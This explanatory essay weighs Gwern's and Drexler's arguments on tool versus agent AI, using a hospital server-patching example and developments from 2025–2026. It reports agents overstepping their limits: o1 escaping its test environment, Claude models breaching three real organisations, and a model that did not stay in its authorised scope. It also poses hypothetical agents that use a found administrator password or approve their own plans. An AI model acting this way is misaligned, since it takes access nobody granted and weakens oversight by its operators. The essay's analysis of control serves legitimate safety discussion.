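His argument about cost starts from the fact that a process can't go faster than its slowest step allows. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, the system can never run more than twice as fast, however good its software becomes. Suppose patching a server takes ten hours of work AI could do, plus two hours waiting for somebody's approval. AI could at best cut the total from twelve hours to two. If attackers start using the flaw within an hour, only a system that doesn't wait for approval can patch it in time.

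People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", each player uses a computer. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. Later, players mostly chose among moves the computer suggested. From around 2007, human mistakes decided more and more games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. This is easy to see in chess because every game has a clear result. In a hospital, people disagree about what a good result is, so their judgement may remain useful for longer.

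The second argument is that a system learns faster if it can choose what to learn from. A program that has seen 99 photos of dogs and one of a cat does better if it can request more photos of cats. A robot arm that moves at random may never pick anything up, and so have no successes to learn from, but one that acts on its best guess can improve with each attempt. AlphaGo, an earlier version of the program that learned Go without human games, first reached a professional's level by studying human moves and became superhuman only by playing against itself.

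But many of the choices Gwern lists take place inside the computer. A program may choose which part of an image to examine, how long to work on a problem or which example to study next. AlphaGo's games against itself had no effect on anyone. A hospital's predictor could have all these abilities without having a password to any other system.

A predictor could also help choose real experiments without carrying them out. Bengio and colleagues propose ranking experiments by how much their results would reduce uncertainty about the competing theories, then letting people perform the best ones. In the pump example, the top-ranked experiment might be to move a few pumps to another network before installing the patch on the rest. This approach keeps much of the benefit of a system choosing its own data, but it is slow if the system needs a million attempts, as a robot arm might.

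The argument about cost is therefore stronger than the one about learning. Some AI researchers have also suggested that agents and tools may specialise instead of competing. Very large models trained to predict fixed data would do most of the intelligent work, and agents would use them to act. But this division doesn't safely separate the two. Gwern noted that GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, could act as an agent although it was trained only to predict text. If a program carries out whatever such a model predicts an agent would do next, the program and the model together form an agent.

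He also questioned whether Google Maps is a passive tool. Millions of drivers follow its directions, which changes the traffic it predicts and can send cars down unsuitable streets. Drivers can reject any route, but most don't, and after a while they may not know the roads well enough to judge.

### What agents add, and what leaders keep

In Section 12 of his report, Drexler argued that general agents add little because customers care about results, such as a safe drive home or a spacecraft design, and not about whether an agent with its own goals produced them. No single result requires every ability an AI might have.

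Drexler and Gwern each rely on an argument that is true almost by definition. Gwern argues that an agent can always match a tool, because it can choose to only give advice. Drexler argues that a full set of AI services can always match an agent, because it includes the services that agents provide. The hospital can't use either argument to decide what to buy, because a real agent may act when it should have given advice, and a real set of services may not yet include the one the hospital needs.

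In Section 27, Drexler accepted that AI would take over "tactical" decisions in which speed is crucial, such as steering a missile or trading shares. But he thought leaders would keep "strategic" decisions, which matter more and are less urgent. If an AI can make excellent decisions, it can also suggest excellent options, and a person in a hurry can still pick one of them.

People can take their time planning a strategy that includes very fast responses. American planners have revised their country's nuclear strategy over decades, though it provides for swift retaliation. The hospital's managers could likewise spend weeks on a rule that the AI would apply in seconds. The rule might let the AI disconnect any infected office computer immediately, but require it to ask before disconnecting anything that keeps a patient alive.

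Drexler also expected leaders to want to keep their authority, since giving it up would bring growing risks and shrinking benefits. This is plausible for presidents and chief executives, but it applies less to the staff below them. A hospital director may still have the right to set the budget years after the last person who understands the patching system has left. Gwern thought operational pressure on the American drone programme was slowly turning human operators into rubber stamps, although nobody had decided to remove them.

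Small decisions can also shape large ones. If AI chooses which flaws to report, estimates their costs and writes the three options the director sees, her choice among them may matter little. To keep real control, she would need competing advice, or enough knowledge to ask for an option that isn't on the list.

### Agents in 2025 and 2026

Agents can now do much longer tasks than when Gwern and Drexler wrote. METR estimates that GPT-5, released in August 2025, can complete half of the software tasks that take a skilled human about three and a half hours. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, the figure is at least 16 hours. Patching a single server usually takes much less time. But the models still fail half of the tasks at these lengths, so the hospital would still want somebody to check the work.

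McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. The growth in use supports Gwern's prediction that people would want agents. The unchanged profit figure gives some support to Drexler's doubts about how much value agents add, although a new technology may take several years to affect profits.

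*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, says that AI companies are trying to make their systems more agentic because customers want this and it makes business sense. It also argues that developers can't get a docile tool just by wanting one, since training an AI to be more effective tends to make it more driven. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix a test that wasn't working.

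In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler says that "agentic" systems mostly organise work on particular tasks and don't pursue goals of their own. Many combine several components, such as one model that plans, others that carry out parts of the plan and another that reviews the result. On this reading, a company that buys an "agent" to process its invoices has bought a chain of services.

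His reading probably fits many of the agents in McKinsey's survey, since processing an invoice has a clear end. It is harder to apply to a product that keeps its own notes, chooses its next step and runs for days. A buyer can't tell from the name whether his reading applies, and would need to know whether the system stops when the job is done, what it remembers afterwards and which steps require a person's approval.

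Anthropic's research shows both trends. The company estimates that Claude led about a quarter of the work in August 2026, which suggests that agents offer something narrower tools don't. But all of the work still had some human involvement, as Drexler would have expected. These figures can't show whether people will still be making the important decisions when Claude leads three quarters of the work.

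### Does a bounded assignment make a bounded system?

Some agents went beyond their assignments in 2026. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* reports Anthropic's disclosure in July that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during tests dating back to April. A harmful software package that Mythos 5 had published ran on 15 systems. The tests had a limited purpose, but somebody had configured them wrongly, so the computers did not enforce the limits.

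In September, Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* described OpenAI's decision not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The decision came after internal tests in which the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope. Better configuration might have prevented the breaches that Anthropic disclosed, but OpenAI's problem was with the model itself.

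The Hugging Face agents also had bounded assignments, since each had only to solve its own task. These cases show that a short assignment can lead to actions far outside it, which is a problem for anyone who relies on the assignment alone for safety. They don't show that the models wanted power for its own sake.

Suppose the hospital tells an agent to patch one server by Friday. The server rejects its password, but the agent finds another administrator's password in an old file. Using that password would let it finish on time. The task is narrow, the deadline is close and the agent has no plans beyond it, yet it has a reason to take access that nobody gave it. Other controls have to limit how the agent does the task, because the instruction only specifies the result.

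A chain of services can become unbounded in another way. Suppose its monitor reports a problem, which starts a new search for flaws, leading to a new plan and another patch. Each service finishes within minutes, but the chain can run for years, steering the hospital towards having no known flaws. As long as a person reads every plan, she can stop the chain or change its direction. If she sets the system to approve plans automatically, the hospital has something very like an agent, even though no single service has changed.

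A predictor can also be turned into an agent. Bengio and colleagues warn that someone could repeatedly ask Scientist AI what an agent would do to achieve a goal, carry out each answer and report the result back. A short program could do this without retraining the model. They propose using another copy of Scientist AI to block dangerous requests, but say that technical measures won't be enough without laws and international agreements.

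Drexler himself wrote that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. This weakens any policy that allows services and bans agents, since a company could turn one into the other by changing a few settings. The distinction is still useful, because more access, longer memory and fewer human decisions all make a system more like an unsafe agent, and the hospital can control each of them separately.

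A hospital could let an agent patch office computers overnight, because staff can restore those from backups. It could require a person to approve any change to the infusion pumps, and use a predictor to decide which changes to review most closely. The approval would have to run on a system that the agent can't alter. Otherwise the agent could approve its own plan to meet a deadline.
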